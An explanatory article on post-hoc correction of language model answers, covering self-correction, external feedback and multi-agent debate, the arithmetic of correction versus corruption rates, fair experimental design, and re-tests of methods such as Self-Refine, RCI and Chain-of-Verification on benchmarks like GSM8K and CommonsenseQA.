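# Post-hoc correction of language model outputs: self-correction, external feedback and multi-agent debate

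## What is post-hoc correction, and what are its three forms?

Post-hoc correction means revising a language model's answer after the model has finished writing it, without changing the model. A model writes the new version in response to criticism of the first. This criticism can come from the same model (self-correction), from an outside source such as a calculator or a search engine (external feedback), or from other copies of the model that answered the same question (multi-agent debate). Researchers use these methods to correct invented facts, faulty reasoning, harmful text and broken code.

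### Models, prompts and sampling

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. In the usual training, which Anthropic's *Glossary* describes, the model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data, then makes it useful for answering questions. The model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what it has learned. The text a user sends is the prompt, and the model continues it one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and for Anthropic's Claude models it averages about 3.5 English characters.

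At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Suppose a model is asked how many pencils are left after a school buys 14 boxes of 12 and hands out 50. The right answer is 168 − 50 = 118. If the model has written "14 × 12 =" and now gives 168 a probability of 80% and 158 a probability of 20%, one run in five will contain an arithmetic error. Because each later token depends on the text before it, that run will probably continue with 158 − 50 and end at 108.

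A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before it turns them into probabilities, so a low temperature widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens. If the odds in the pencil problem are four to one at temperature 1, they become sixteen to one at 0.5 and two to one at 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

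Even at temperature 0, two identical requests can produce different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different sum. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, found that such small differences in early tokens can lead to a different chain of reasoning and affect accuracy. Some recent models do not let users change the temperature. Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, rejects any request with a non-default value, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*.

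A first answer is therefore one of many that the same model could have produced. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) begin *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* by asking why a model that can correct its own answer doesn't give the correct one at once. Part of the reason is chance. The model in the pencil example gets the product right four times out of five, so when it gets it wrong, a second look has a fair chance of catching the error. If the model favored 158, a second look would be much less likely to help.

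### The critic and the refiner

Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, describe correction with three functions:

- The language model maps an input x to an output y.
- The critic maps the pair (x, y) to feedback f.
- The refiner maps (x, y, f) to a new output y′.

In the pencil problem, x is the question and y is the solution that ends in 108. The feedback f might be the remark that 14 × 12 is 168, and y′ would then be a solution that ends in 118. The survey compares the three parts to a patient, a doctor and a treatment.

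Feedback can be a single bit (right or wrong), a numerical score, or a paragraph that identifies the faulty line and proposes a fix. A score is easy for other software to use but gives the refiner little help, since it does not show where the mistake is. The cycle of criticism and rewriting can run once or repeat until the output is good enough or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

One model with three different prompts can perform all three functions. Some methods skip the explicit feedback and just ask the model for a better version. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this direct refinement.

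### Why correct afterwards?

In training-time correction, developers use feedback earlier, to change the model's parameters. In the best-known example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare model outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training of the first. Pan and colleagues list three obstacles: outsiders could not fine-tune large closed models such as GPT-4, suitable feedback may not exist yet during training, and the feedback has to take a form that training can optimize, such as a number.

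Generation-time correction steers the model while it produces its answer, without changing its parameters. One version scores each reasoning step and continues only from the promising ones. This requires a critic that can judge unfinished work, which is hard for a task like summarization, where a reader can properly assess the summary only once it is complete. Another version generates many full answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The survey also classifies this as generation-time correction. The critic scores finished answers, which slightly blurs the boundary with post-hoc correction, but the method only selects among answers and doesn't rewrite them.

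Post-hoc correction avoids most of these obstacles. It needs no access to the parameters, so anyone who can prompt a model can try it. The feedback can be in plain language, from the exact location of an error to a general suggestion about style, and a person can read it afterwards to see why the answer changed.

Post-hoc correction is older than today's chatbots. In machine translation it is called automatic post-editing, and researchers have long trained separate models to correct the output of translation systems, using either human corrections or artificial examples of errors. Large language models removed the need to train a separate model for each task, because a general model can correct a draft translation when prompted.

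Recent models have made generation and revision harder to separate. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of reasoning, often with checks and retractions, before it answers. If it fixes the slip in 14 × 12 during that reasoning, the correction is part of generation, and the user may never see the 158. Anthropic tells developers to delete self-check instructions when they move older prompts to Claude Opus 5, because the model already verifies its work and the instructions make it check too much. Post-hoc correction starts with the errors that remain after this internal checking. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, found that additional correction methods gave reasoning models limited gains and took a lot of extra time, though QwQ, one of the models they tested, did improve on most of the datasets.

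### Three ways to correct the same slip

Suppose now that the model has finished its answer to the pencil problem and the answer is 108.

In **self-correction**, the same model acts as critic and refiner and receives no new information. Huang and colleagues, using prompts taken largely from earlier work, told the model to "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", then asked it to improve the answer based on those problems. One round takes three calls to the model, for the answer, the review and the revision. In the pencil problem, the model would have to reread its working and notice that 14 × 12 is not 158. The method relies on the model's ability to judge its own work. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites as its motivation the idea from computational complexity theory that checking a solution is typically easier than finding one.

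Two examples from Huang and colleagues show that a model reviewing its own answer can fix a mistake or report one that isn't there. In the first, a host invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, at $2 per bag, because a quarter of the guests will not come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the four absent friends and then also multiplied by 0.75, which counted the absences twice and gave 9 bags and $18. On review, it found the mistake and changed the answer to the correct $24. In the second, a man eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and yogurts are sold at four for $5. The model correctly calculated a total of $75, but when asked to find problems, it said the calculation contained a mistake. The researchers present this case as a failed correction.

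In correction with **external feedback**, information about the answer comes from outside the model that wrote it. A program could extract the expression 14 × 12 and compute 168, and the model would rewrite its solution using that number. Other sources include a search engine, a set of software tests, or a separate model trained to criticize answers. This form relies on an outside signal that is trustworthy and covers the error in question. A calculator would catch the pencil slip but not the error behind the $18 for gift bags, because each operation in that solution was correct (16 − 4 = 12, 12 × 0.75 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18) and the mistake was in the reading of the problem.

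In **multi-agent debate**, several instances of a model answer the question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. The instances can be copies of one model, since sampling alone will make some of their answers differ. With three copies and the 20% chance of a slip assumed earlier, all three reach 118 in 51% of cases, and all three make the same slip in just under 1%. In the remaining 48% they disagree, and any copy that wrote 108 reads at least one solution with a different product. Debate relies on this disagreement, so it does not help when every copy has made the same mistake. It also does not by itself establish which answer is right, and Ji and colleagues note that models in a debate sometimes give up a correct answer when influenced by a wrong one.

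### What "self-correction" means

The literature uses "self-correction" in both a broad and a narrow sense, which causes much apparent disagreement. Pan and colleagues use both senses in the same survey. The phrase "diverse self-correction strategies" in their subtitle covers training, tools and debate, but a later section uses "self-correction" only for a model that criticizes its own output. Kamoi and colleagues define it as any refinement of a model's response by language models at the time of use, possibly with external tools. Tie and colleagues also include fine-tuned systems. The classification of debate is unsettled too. Ji and colleagues treat it as a kind of external feedback within self-correction, and *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also lists it among "extrinsic" approaches, next to tools and trained critics.

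The difference affects results. Tie and colleagues tested a method called Reflexion in two versions and averaged the scores over several models. On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points from the baseline when the method ran without external tools and rose by 7 points when it had them. Under the broad definition both are results about self-correction. (Tools do not account for everything: another method in the same comparison, Self-Refine, gained almost 5 points on those questions without any.)

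Huang and colleagues introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a model revising its answer without external or human feedback. From here on, "self-correction" means only this. Revision that uses outside information is called "correction with external feedback", and debate counts as a separate form even when all the participants are copies of one model.

### Votes, oracle labels and benchmarks

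The simplest alternative to all three forms is majority voting, which many papers call self-consistency. It samples several independent answers to the same question and takes the most frequent one. Because no instance reads or revises an answer, Kamoi and colleagues keep voting separate from correction and treat it as a baseline. In the pencil example, a single answer is wrong 20% of the time, while a vote among three is wrong about 10% of the time. Voting increases errors when the model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one. If the chance of the slip is 60%, a vote among three is wrong about 65% of the time, and adding more samples raises the error rate further.

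An oracle label is the known correct answer to a test question, used to guide or stop the revision. In the experiments that Huang and colleagues re-examined, the procedure compared each answer with the label and revised only the wrong ones, so revision could not lower the score. Real users have no such label, and as the researchers point out, they would have little reason to ask the model if they did.

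Three benchmarks, meaning standard sets of test questions, recur in this research:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems written by people, with 1,319 in its test set. The gift-bag and yogurt problems come from it.
- CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The wrong options often look relevant to the question, which can tempt a model away from a correct first choice.
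- HotpotQA asks factual questions whose answers require a combination of several facts. Some experiments supply documents or a search tool, and others test the model from memory alone.

Tie and colleagues drew about 100 questions from each dataset, and Huang and colleagues also used 100 for HotpotQA. For one model with accuracy near 80% on 100 questions, the standard error is about four percentage points, so a change of two or three points may be noise. A high starting score also leaves little room for improvement. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of 200 sampled GSM8K problems in August 2023 before any revision, so revision could fix at most nine answers but could make any of the 191 correct ones wrong.

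## How can one tell whether a revision step helps?

Comparing accuracy before and after revision shows the net effect, but not how many wrong answers the revision fixed or how many right ones it spoiled. When GPT-4 reviewed its answers to the 200 GSM8K problems once, the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. As *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows, GPT-4 may have fixed none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, fixed all nine and spoiled 17, or done something in between.

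One also can't tell from the totals whether the loss was due to chance. If a changed answer is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, eight changes would all go the same way less than 1% of the time, but 26 changes would split 9 to 17 or more unevenly about 17% of the time. An experimenter has to record whether each answer was right before and after revision to tell these cases apart.

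### The break-even point

Two rates describe what a revision step does. The correction rate c is the share of initially wrong answers that the step makes right. The corruption rate γ (gamma) is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. Let p₀ be the accuracy of the first answers and p₁ the accuracy after revision. Wrong answers make up 1 − p₀ of all questions, so corrections add (1 − p₀)c to the accuracy. Right answers make up p₀, so corruptions take away p₀γ. The change is therefore

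p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

This is an accounting identity, not a theory about language models. It holds for any set of questions, as long as the experimenter scores both answers to every question by the same rule. The rule can be a match with the known answer or, for a program, success on a set of tests. Accuracy rises when the first term is larger than the second, which means

c > γ × p₀/(1 − p₀)

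The fraction p₀/(1 − p₀) is the number of right answers for every wrong one. It is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. To keep its accuracy at 95%, a model must correct wrong answers at 19 times the rate at which it corrupts right ones. If it corrupts more than one right answer in 19 (5.3%), it loses accuracy even if it fixes every error.

The same behavior can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one. Take a step that fixes 40% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones:

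| First accuracy | Multiplier | Correction rate needed to break even | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5% | +17.5 |
| 75% | 3 | 15% | +6.3 |
| 90% | 9 | 45% | −0.5 |
| 95% | 19 | 95% | −2.8 |

The effect of a revision step on accuracy depends on the model's starting accuracy as well as on how often the step fixes wrong answers and spoils right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested self-correction on 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and the larger Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, both fixed 35.0% of their errors. The small model spoiled 19.1% of its right answers and the large one only 5.4%, yet the small model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points while the large one's fell by 1.1. The small model had started at 17.4%, with 230 right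 answers to lose and 1,089 wrong ones to fix. The large one had started at 89.3%, so it needed to fix about 46% of its errors to make up for spoiling 5.4% of its right answers.

### Two models that swap roles

Reitich gives an example in which both the rates and the starting points differ. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, each attempted the same 500 computer-generated arithmetic problems alone, then again with the other model's worked solution in the prompt. The same accounting applies, although this is not self-correction because the prompt did not ask for a critique.

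| | Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solutions | Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 419 | 173 |
| Wrong at first | 81 | 327 |
| Corrections | 32 (c = 39.5%) | 263 (c = 80.4%) |
| Corruptions | 114 (γ = 27.2%) | 10 (γ = 5.8%) |
| Accuracy | 83.8% → 67.4% | 34.6% → 85.2% |

Llama 3.2 changed more answers from right to wrong than it had initially got wrong, so even correcting every wrong answer would not have prevented a net loss. The identity can also be used to calculate how each model's rates would have affected accuracy from the other's starting point. With Llama 3.2's correction rate of 39.5% and corruption rate of 27.2%, a model starting at Mistral's accuracy of 34.6% would have gained about 16 percentage points. With Mistral's rates, a model starting at Llama 3.2's accuracy of 83.8% would have gained about 8. Llama 3.2 therefore lost accuracy because its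 corruption rate and starting accuracy were both high.

It would be a mistake to read these rates as fixed traits of the two models. They belong to a whole set-up, which includes the prompt, the questions and whatever else the model sees. In a second experiment, Reitich took 357 short Python programs by Llama 3.2 that passed their tests and had the model revise them. The revision broke 28 of them. When the prompt also contained a helper text by Mistral, it broke 100. (All the programs worked at the start, so this experiment measures only the harm. The helper text might have repaired some faulty programs.)

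The wording of the revision prompt also affects the result. Zhang gave 11 models five different revision prompts for the same first answers on BoolQ. Prompts that pushed a model to change its answer increased corruptions (correct answers changed to wrong ones) more than corrections. Average accuracy fell under all five prompts, and fell least under a neutral request to double-check.

The software that extracts the answers can also change the measured rates. In one of Zhang's GSM8K runs, OLMo 3 7B had 533 right answers both before and after revision, and no answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The software kept the first answer unless the model's output included an explicit request for a change in the required format, so this stability was not evidence of good judgment. In another check, OLMo 3.1 32B scored 48.6% under a similar rule but 26.8% when the software scored the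 revised text directly. Some apparent corruption may therefore be a formatting failure, and the rule may explain some of the apparent stability.

### Repeated rounds

If one round helps, it is tempting to run several. Suppose that c and γ stay the same in every round, and let pₜ be the accuracy after round t. The right answers after the next round are the ones that survived plus the ones the model has just fixed:

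pₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)pₜ + c(1 − pₜ)

Accuracy stops changing when corrections and corruptions balance, which happens at

p* = c/(c + γ)

Each round multiplies the distance between the model's accuracy and this limit by 1 − c − γ. With the rates of 40% and 5% used above, the limit is 88.9% and each round shrinks the distance to 55% of its previous size. Over three rounds, a model that starts at 50% rises toward the limit, reaching 67.5%, 77.1% and 82.4%, and one that starts at 95% falls toward it, reaching 92.3%, 90.7% and 89.9%.

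Rearranging the condition for a useful first round gives p₀ < c/(c + γ). The right-hand side is the limit, so a step helps exactly when the model's initial accuracy is below it. If the rates stay constant and a right answer is more likely than a wrong one to be right after revision, further rounds cannot restore accuracy lost in the first.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this limit and tested it in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They used two measures from the same group's earlier paper, *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which calls 1 − γ the "confidence level" and c the "critique score". They measured both in a single round and used them to predict accuracy in the next few. For Llama 3 8B, predicted accuracy closely matched measured accuracy over five rounds on a range of datasets. The researchers also varied the starting accuracy from 0 to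 100% by choosing which first answers the model saw, and accuracy still converged to the same value. When the revision prompt was "Are you sure?", accuracy on GSM8K fell toward a limit below its starting point.

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, published in April, reached the same condition independently. Their rule is to continue revising only when

ECR/EIR > Acc/(1 − Acc)

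ECR, the error correction rate, is c; EIR, the error introduction rate, is γ; and Acc, the current accuracy, is p₀. Dividing both sides of the break-even condition by γ gives their formula.

Liu and Meng tested seven models on GSM8K, the harder MATH problems and StrategyQA, a set of multi-step yes/no questions. After revision, OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and OpenAI's o4-mini stayed level. The other four, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. The three that avoided a loss turned fewer than 0.5% of their correct answers into wrong ones, a rate that Liu and Meng describe as a sharp boundary. That figure is best read as a description of these models on these tasks, because the correction rate needed to break even depends on initial accuracy. A model that corrupts 0.5% of its correct answers must fix 1.5% of its wrong ones if it starts at 75% accuracy,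 but 9.5% if it starts at 95%.

Their experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, is more informative because it changed the corruption rate directly. A prompt that put verification first cut the rate from 2% to 0% and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. (A corruption rate of 2% can remove at most two points per round, so the original loss presumably built up over several rounds.) With the corruption rate γ at zero, the identity reduces to (1 − p₀)c, so a gain of 0.2 points means that the model fixed very few of its errors.

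### When constant rates are a bad assumption

The formula for repeated rounds assumes constant rates, but the rates are likely to change because some errors are easy to fix and others are beyond the model's ability. Suppose that 50 of 100 wrong answers have an 80% chance of being corrected in each round, the other 50 have no chance, and the step never spoils a right answer. The first round fixes 40, a correction rate of 40%. Only ten of the remaining 60 errors are fixable, so the second round fixes eight and the rate drops to 13%. Under the constant-rate formula, accuracy would approach 100%, but half of the original errors will never be corrected.

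Programming seems to be such a case. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* studied GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as they repeatedly repaired their own programs, and found that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task. A correction rate averaged over all tasks therefore describes few of them well.

A change in the mix of questions causes similar trouble even with a single round. Reitich's arithmetic problems had five levels of nesting. In the experiment where Mistral was given Llama 3.2's solutions, rates averaged over all levels predicted the later accuracy on new problems to within about 0.8 points, as long as the mix stayed the same. When the test consisted of a single level, the average error was 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. Questions outside such generated sets often have no convenient difficulty label. On GSM8K, Reitich found that features such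 as question length were of little use for predicting where revision would help.

Chains of different steps are even harder to predict. In another of Reitich's tests, Mistral answered alone, then answered again with Llama 3.2's solution, and Qwen 2.5 checked the result and replaced it if necessary. A prediction that combined the averaged rates of the two revision steps missed the final accuracy by 12.1 points on one group of problems. The outcome of a step depends on more than whether the answer it receives is right or wrong.

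Yang and colleagues ran their tests under conditions that favored constant rates. The model saw only its latest answer, so it had no information about how many rounds had passed or what it had already tried. They checked directly that the rates stayed nearly constant, but they report this only for Llama 3 8B. The rates might not stay constant in a system that keeps a full history of its attempts.

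The way accuracy changes from round to round can reveal a problem. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) tested a system in which GPT-4 diagnoses the type of error before repairing it. Accuracy was 58.4% without correction, and 73.4%, 78.2%, 79.8% and 79.6% with up to one, two, three and four rounds. The second and third gains were each about a third of the one before, roughly as constant rates would predict, although this system can also stop early or restore an older answer. Self-Refine, an earlier method in the same comparison, lost accuracy in the second round and then recovered. Constant rates produce such a zigzag only if c + γ is above 1, which would mean that a wrong answer is more likely to end up right than a right answer is to stay right.

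### What a fair test needs

Accurate counts of corrections and corruptions can still come from an unfair experiment. Kamoi and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about self-correction to papers that did not make clear what they were testing. They separate three research questions:

- Can a model improve its best possible first answer using only its own abilities?
- Can it improve its best possible first answer with the help of external information?
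- Is the final answer better than what other methods would produce?

The "best possible" first answer is one that the model wrote with a good prompt and with all the information that the revision step can use, as far as that information could have helped at that stage. The three questions call for different experiments:

| Question | First answer | Information available | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
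| Improvement from the model's own abilities | Best possible | Same for answer and revision | First answer |
| Improvement with external information | Best possible | Revision may have more | First answer |
| Better than other methods | Any | Any realistic source | Strong alternatives at similar cost |

These experiments must not use oracle labels to decide which answers the model revises or when it stops. If labels restrict revision to wrong answers, γ is zero and accuracy after t rounds is 1 − (1 − c)ᵗ(1 − p₀), which rises toward 100% for any correction rate c above zero. Even a poor reviser that fixes one error in ten each round would take a model from 60% to 76% in five rounds. Labels are still needed for scoring, because c and γ can't be measured without them.

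A weak first prompt is harder to spot. It leaves errors that better instructions could have prevented, which lowers p₀ and makes the break-even condition easier to meet. Kamoi and colleagues found that several well-known early papers had used either weak first prompts or oracle labels. The large gain of Llama 3.1 8B in Zhang's data is somewhat suspect for the same reason, because its first score of 17.4% is very low for grade-school problems. A better first prompt might have achieved much of the gain without any revision.

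External information can create the same imbalance. Suppose a model answers a factual question from memory and then revises the answer with a search engine. Any improvement may come from the search rather than the revision, because the model could have searched before it answered. Kamoi and colleagues therefore consider this an unfair test of whether external information helps a model correct its best possible initial answer. Feedback from running a program avoids this problem because the model has to write the program first. Researchers can still use the search design to compare the method with other methods, where only the quality of the final answer matters.

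Testing whether a revision step helps requires a baseline that uses a similar amount of computation. One round of self-correction takes three calls, so the natural baseline is a majority vote among three answers. For two rounds, it is a vote among five. Even this comparison can favor revision, because each later call uses extra computation to process the earlier text. Another strong baseline is to generate several answers and have a verifier choose the best one. Kamoi and colleagues found that many studies left such baselines out. *CyberCorrect* does include a vote among five answers, which scored 67.5%, compared with 79.8% for the new system. But that system samples five solutions just to detect errors, then adds confidence ratings, checks of each step and revisions, so some of its lead may come from the extra computation.

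Baselines that use little compute can do surprisingly well. Tie and colleagues found that plain chain-of-thought prompting was competitive with self-correction methods in accuracy and efficiency. This kind of prompting asks a model to reason step by step before it answers.

The measured benefit of revision in the role-swap experiment also depends on the baseline. Mistral gained 50.6 points when it saw Llama 3.2's solutions. But Llama 3.2 alone had solved 83.8% of the same problems, and the two models together reached 85.2%, so adding Mistral to Llama 3.2 gained 1.4 points, or seven problems out of 500. Kamoi and colleagues accept experiments with two different models as evidence on whether a method beats its rivals, but not on whether a model can improve its own answers.

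Negative results also need fair conditions. A paper reporting that revision fails should have used a strong revision prompt, and it should state whether it withheld tools that a real user would have had. Kamoi and colleagues also recommend measuring the feedback itself, for example by checking how often the critic detects an error. Without that measurement, one cannot tell whether a low correction rate means that the critic missed errors or that the refiner failed to fix errors the critic had found.

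## How does a model correct its own answer, and did the first results hold up?

Much of the early research on self-correction builds on three methods from 2023. Self-Refine has a model criticize and rewrite its answer several times. RCI asks the model to find problems in its answer and then fix them. Chain-of-Verification turns the claims in an answer into questions, which the model answers separately. All three papers reported gains, but re-tests in 2023 and 2024 traced some of these gains to oracle labels and weak first prompts. The experiments used models that are now old, from GPT-3.5 to Llama 3.1, so the results are not a guide to current systems.

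### The Self-Refine loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used a single model with three prompts, one each for writing, criticizing and rewriting. The loop works as follows:

1. The model reads the task and a few worked examples, and writes a first answer y₀.
2. The model reads the task, its latest answer yₜ and some examples of good feedback, and writes feedback fₜ.
3. If the feedback signals that the answer is good enough, or the loop has reached its limit, the process stops.
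4. Otherwise the model reads the task and the full history (y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ) and writes yₜ₊₁. The loop returns to step 2.

The history is meant to help the model avoid repeating its mistakes. The researchers allowed at most four rounds and set the stopping rule separately for each task. For tasks with several criteria, the last version is not always the best. In one run on inventing acronyms, the model scored its four successive attempts 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. The system therefore kept the highest-scoring version for this task.

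The example feedback in the prompts is specific and suggests an action. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, the feedback is that the loop makes it slow and could be replaced with the formula N(N + 1)/2. Specific feedback helped more on some tasks than on others. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. When it rewrote programs to run faster, the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

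The paper reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks. These are the scores before and after the loop for two of its models:

| Task and measure | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (comparisons won) | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Sentiment reversal (comparisons won) | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Acronyms (comparisons won) | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Code readability (well-named variables) | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
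| Constrained generation (required words used) | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Code optimization (programs made faster) | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| GSM8K (problems solved) | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

The first three rows measure whether a language model preferred the first answer or the revised one, not accuracy. The 49-point "gain" in dialogue is therefore the revised answers' lead in those comparisons. The researchers also judged 150 examples per task themselves, without knowing which answer was which. They preferred the revised dialogue response in 48% of cases and the first one in 20%. For sentiment reversal, an automatic classifier found that GPT-3.5 had made reviews negative 92% of the time before revision and 93.6% after it. The revised reviews won mostly because their language was stronger, not because the first versions had failed.

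On GSM8K, the method barely improved accuracy. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. When the loop ran only on answers that oracle labels marked as wrong, ChatGPT gained 1.4 points and an older GPT-3.5 model gained 4.8.

With strong models, the critic was the weaker part of the system. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures in math and code optimization. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The refiner mishandled good feedback in only 6%. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, often couldn't write feedback in the required format, and even when it received correct feedback, it tended to repeat its old answer or invent a conversation.

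### Finding problems and fixing them

Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, developed RCI (short for "recursively criticizes and improves") mainly to control a computer. The model writes a plan, criticizes it and improves it. It then adapts each action to the current web page and to the commands the software accepts. These adjustments are "implicit" RCI because the model makes them without first writing a critique.

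For reasoning questions, RCI uses the two general prompts from the gift-bag example, one to find problems and one to improve the answer. In an example from the paper, Valerie earns $5,000 a month, half of what her brother earns, and their mother earns twice their combined salary. The task is to find the family's total. The model first answers $30,000, which is the mother's salary alone. After generating a critique that the total should include everyone, it revises the answer to $45,000.

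With GPT-3.5 in early 2023, RCI raised accuracy on all eight reasoning benchmarks, for example from 78.0% to 85.4% on GSM8K and from 64.6% to 68.1% on CommonsenseQA. But the loop ran for at most two rounds and stopped as soon as the answer matched the oracle label. In runs without labels, reported in the paper's appendix, accuracy fell on seven of the eight benchmarks, dropping to 72.8% on GSM8K and 46.1% on CommonsenseQA.

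The labels kept right answers from being changed and ensured that the model was asked to "find problems" only when its answer was wrong. Without the labels, the same prompt wrongly implies that a correct answer contains a mistake.

Even on the web tasks for which RCI was designed, a written critique did not always help. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (2023) varied the number of critiques of the plan. One critique raised success at ticking checkboxes from 87–94% to 94–100%, depending on the number of implicit rounds. On a simple button-clicking task, the agent succeeded every time without a critique, so there were no errors to fix, and one critique lowered success to 84–92%.

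### Checking an answer piece by piece

Chain-of-Verification avoids asking for a general opinion of the whole answer. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divided the work into four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft in the light of its answers.

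In the paper's example, the task is to name politicians born in New York City, and the draft includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. The model then generates questions about where each was born, answers "Chicago" and "Boston", and removes both names.

The split can help because a question about a single fact is easier to answer than a request for a whole list. Both politicians have strong links to New York, which probably makes the model more likely to list them, but a question about Bloomberg's birthplace asks directly for the relevant fact. Only about 17% of the names Llama 65B listed in such tasks were right, yet it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly.

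Hiding the draft while the model answers the questions also helps, because a model that can see its earlier claim is more likely to repeat it. The researchers therefore compared several versions of step 3. In the "joint" version, the model writes and answers the questions in one prompt that contains the draft. In the "two-step" version, it answers them all in a new prompt without the draft. In the "factored" version, each question gets its own prompt, so the answers can't influence one another. The "factor+revise" version adds an explicit comparison of each answer with the draft.

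In biographies, an automatic checker found support for 55.9% of the facts in ordinary answers, 60.8% with the joint version, 63.7% with the factored version and 71.4% with the explicit comparison. In the factored version, open questions ("Where was she born?") worked better than yes/no questions. In some examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes/no question suggested.

Much of the improvement came from deleting claims. On the lists of people by birthplace, the two-step version raised precision, the share of listed names that are right, from 17% to 36%. But the average list shrank from about three and a half names to about one, with 77% fewer wrong names and 36% fewer right ones. The biographies lost a smaller share of their supported facts. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 9.3 supported facts per biography before and 8.8 after, while unsupported ones fell from about 7.3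 to 3.5. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a user minds a missing fact compared with a false one. Deletion does not explain all of the improvement, because on short factual questions with several answers, the factored version also increased the share of correct answers that the model found, from 38% to 46%.

The method can only use what the model already knows. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that in specialized fields such as engineering, the method may confirm a wrong answer. In the original experiments, a system with a search engine still did better on very rare facts. Kamoi and colleagues consider tasks like these exceptionally well suited to self-correction, because the answer splits into parts that the model can check one at a time. A chain of arithmetic is harder to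 split this way because each step depends on the one before.

### The re-test without labels

In 2023, Huang and colleagues repeated the reasoning experiments with and without oracle labels. They used the RCI prompts for GSM8K and CommonsenseQA and an earlier paper's prompts for HotpotQA, and allowed up to two rounds. GPT-3.5 answered the full GSM8K and CommonsenseQA sets, GPT-4 answered 200 questions from each, and both answered 100 from HotpotQA. All figures are percentages of right answers:

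| Model and benchmark | First answer | With labels | No labels, round 1 | No labels, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

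With labels, every score rose. Without them, none did.

The gains made with labels are weak evidence of reasoning, because random guessing could produce most of them on CommonsenseQA. Each question has five options, so four remain once a label shows that the first choice is wrong. Picking an untried option at random would fix a quarter of the wrong answers in the first round and a third of the rest in the second, or half in all. That would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

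The fall to 38.1% is the most striking result in the table. The first round must have changed at least about half of GPT-3.5's right answers to wrong ones, and more if it also corrected any wrong answers. One question asked what a fencing thrust with a sharp sword towards a person would result in. The model correctly chose "puncture wound". When told to find problems with its answer, it reasoned that fencers normally use blunted swords and switched to "competition".

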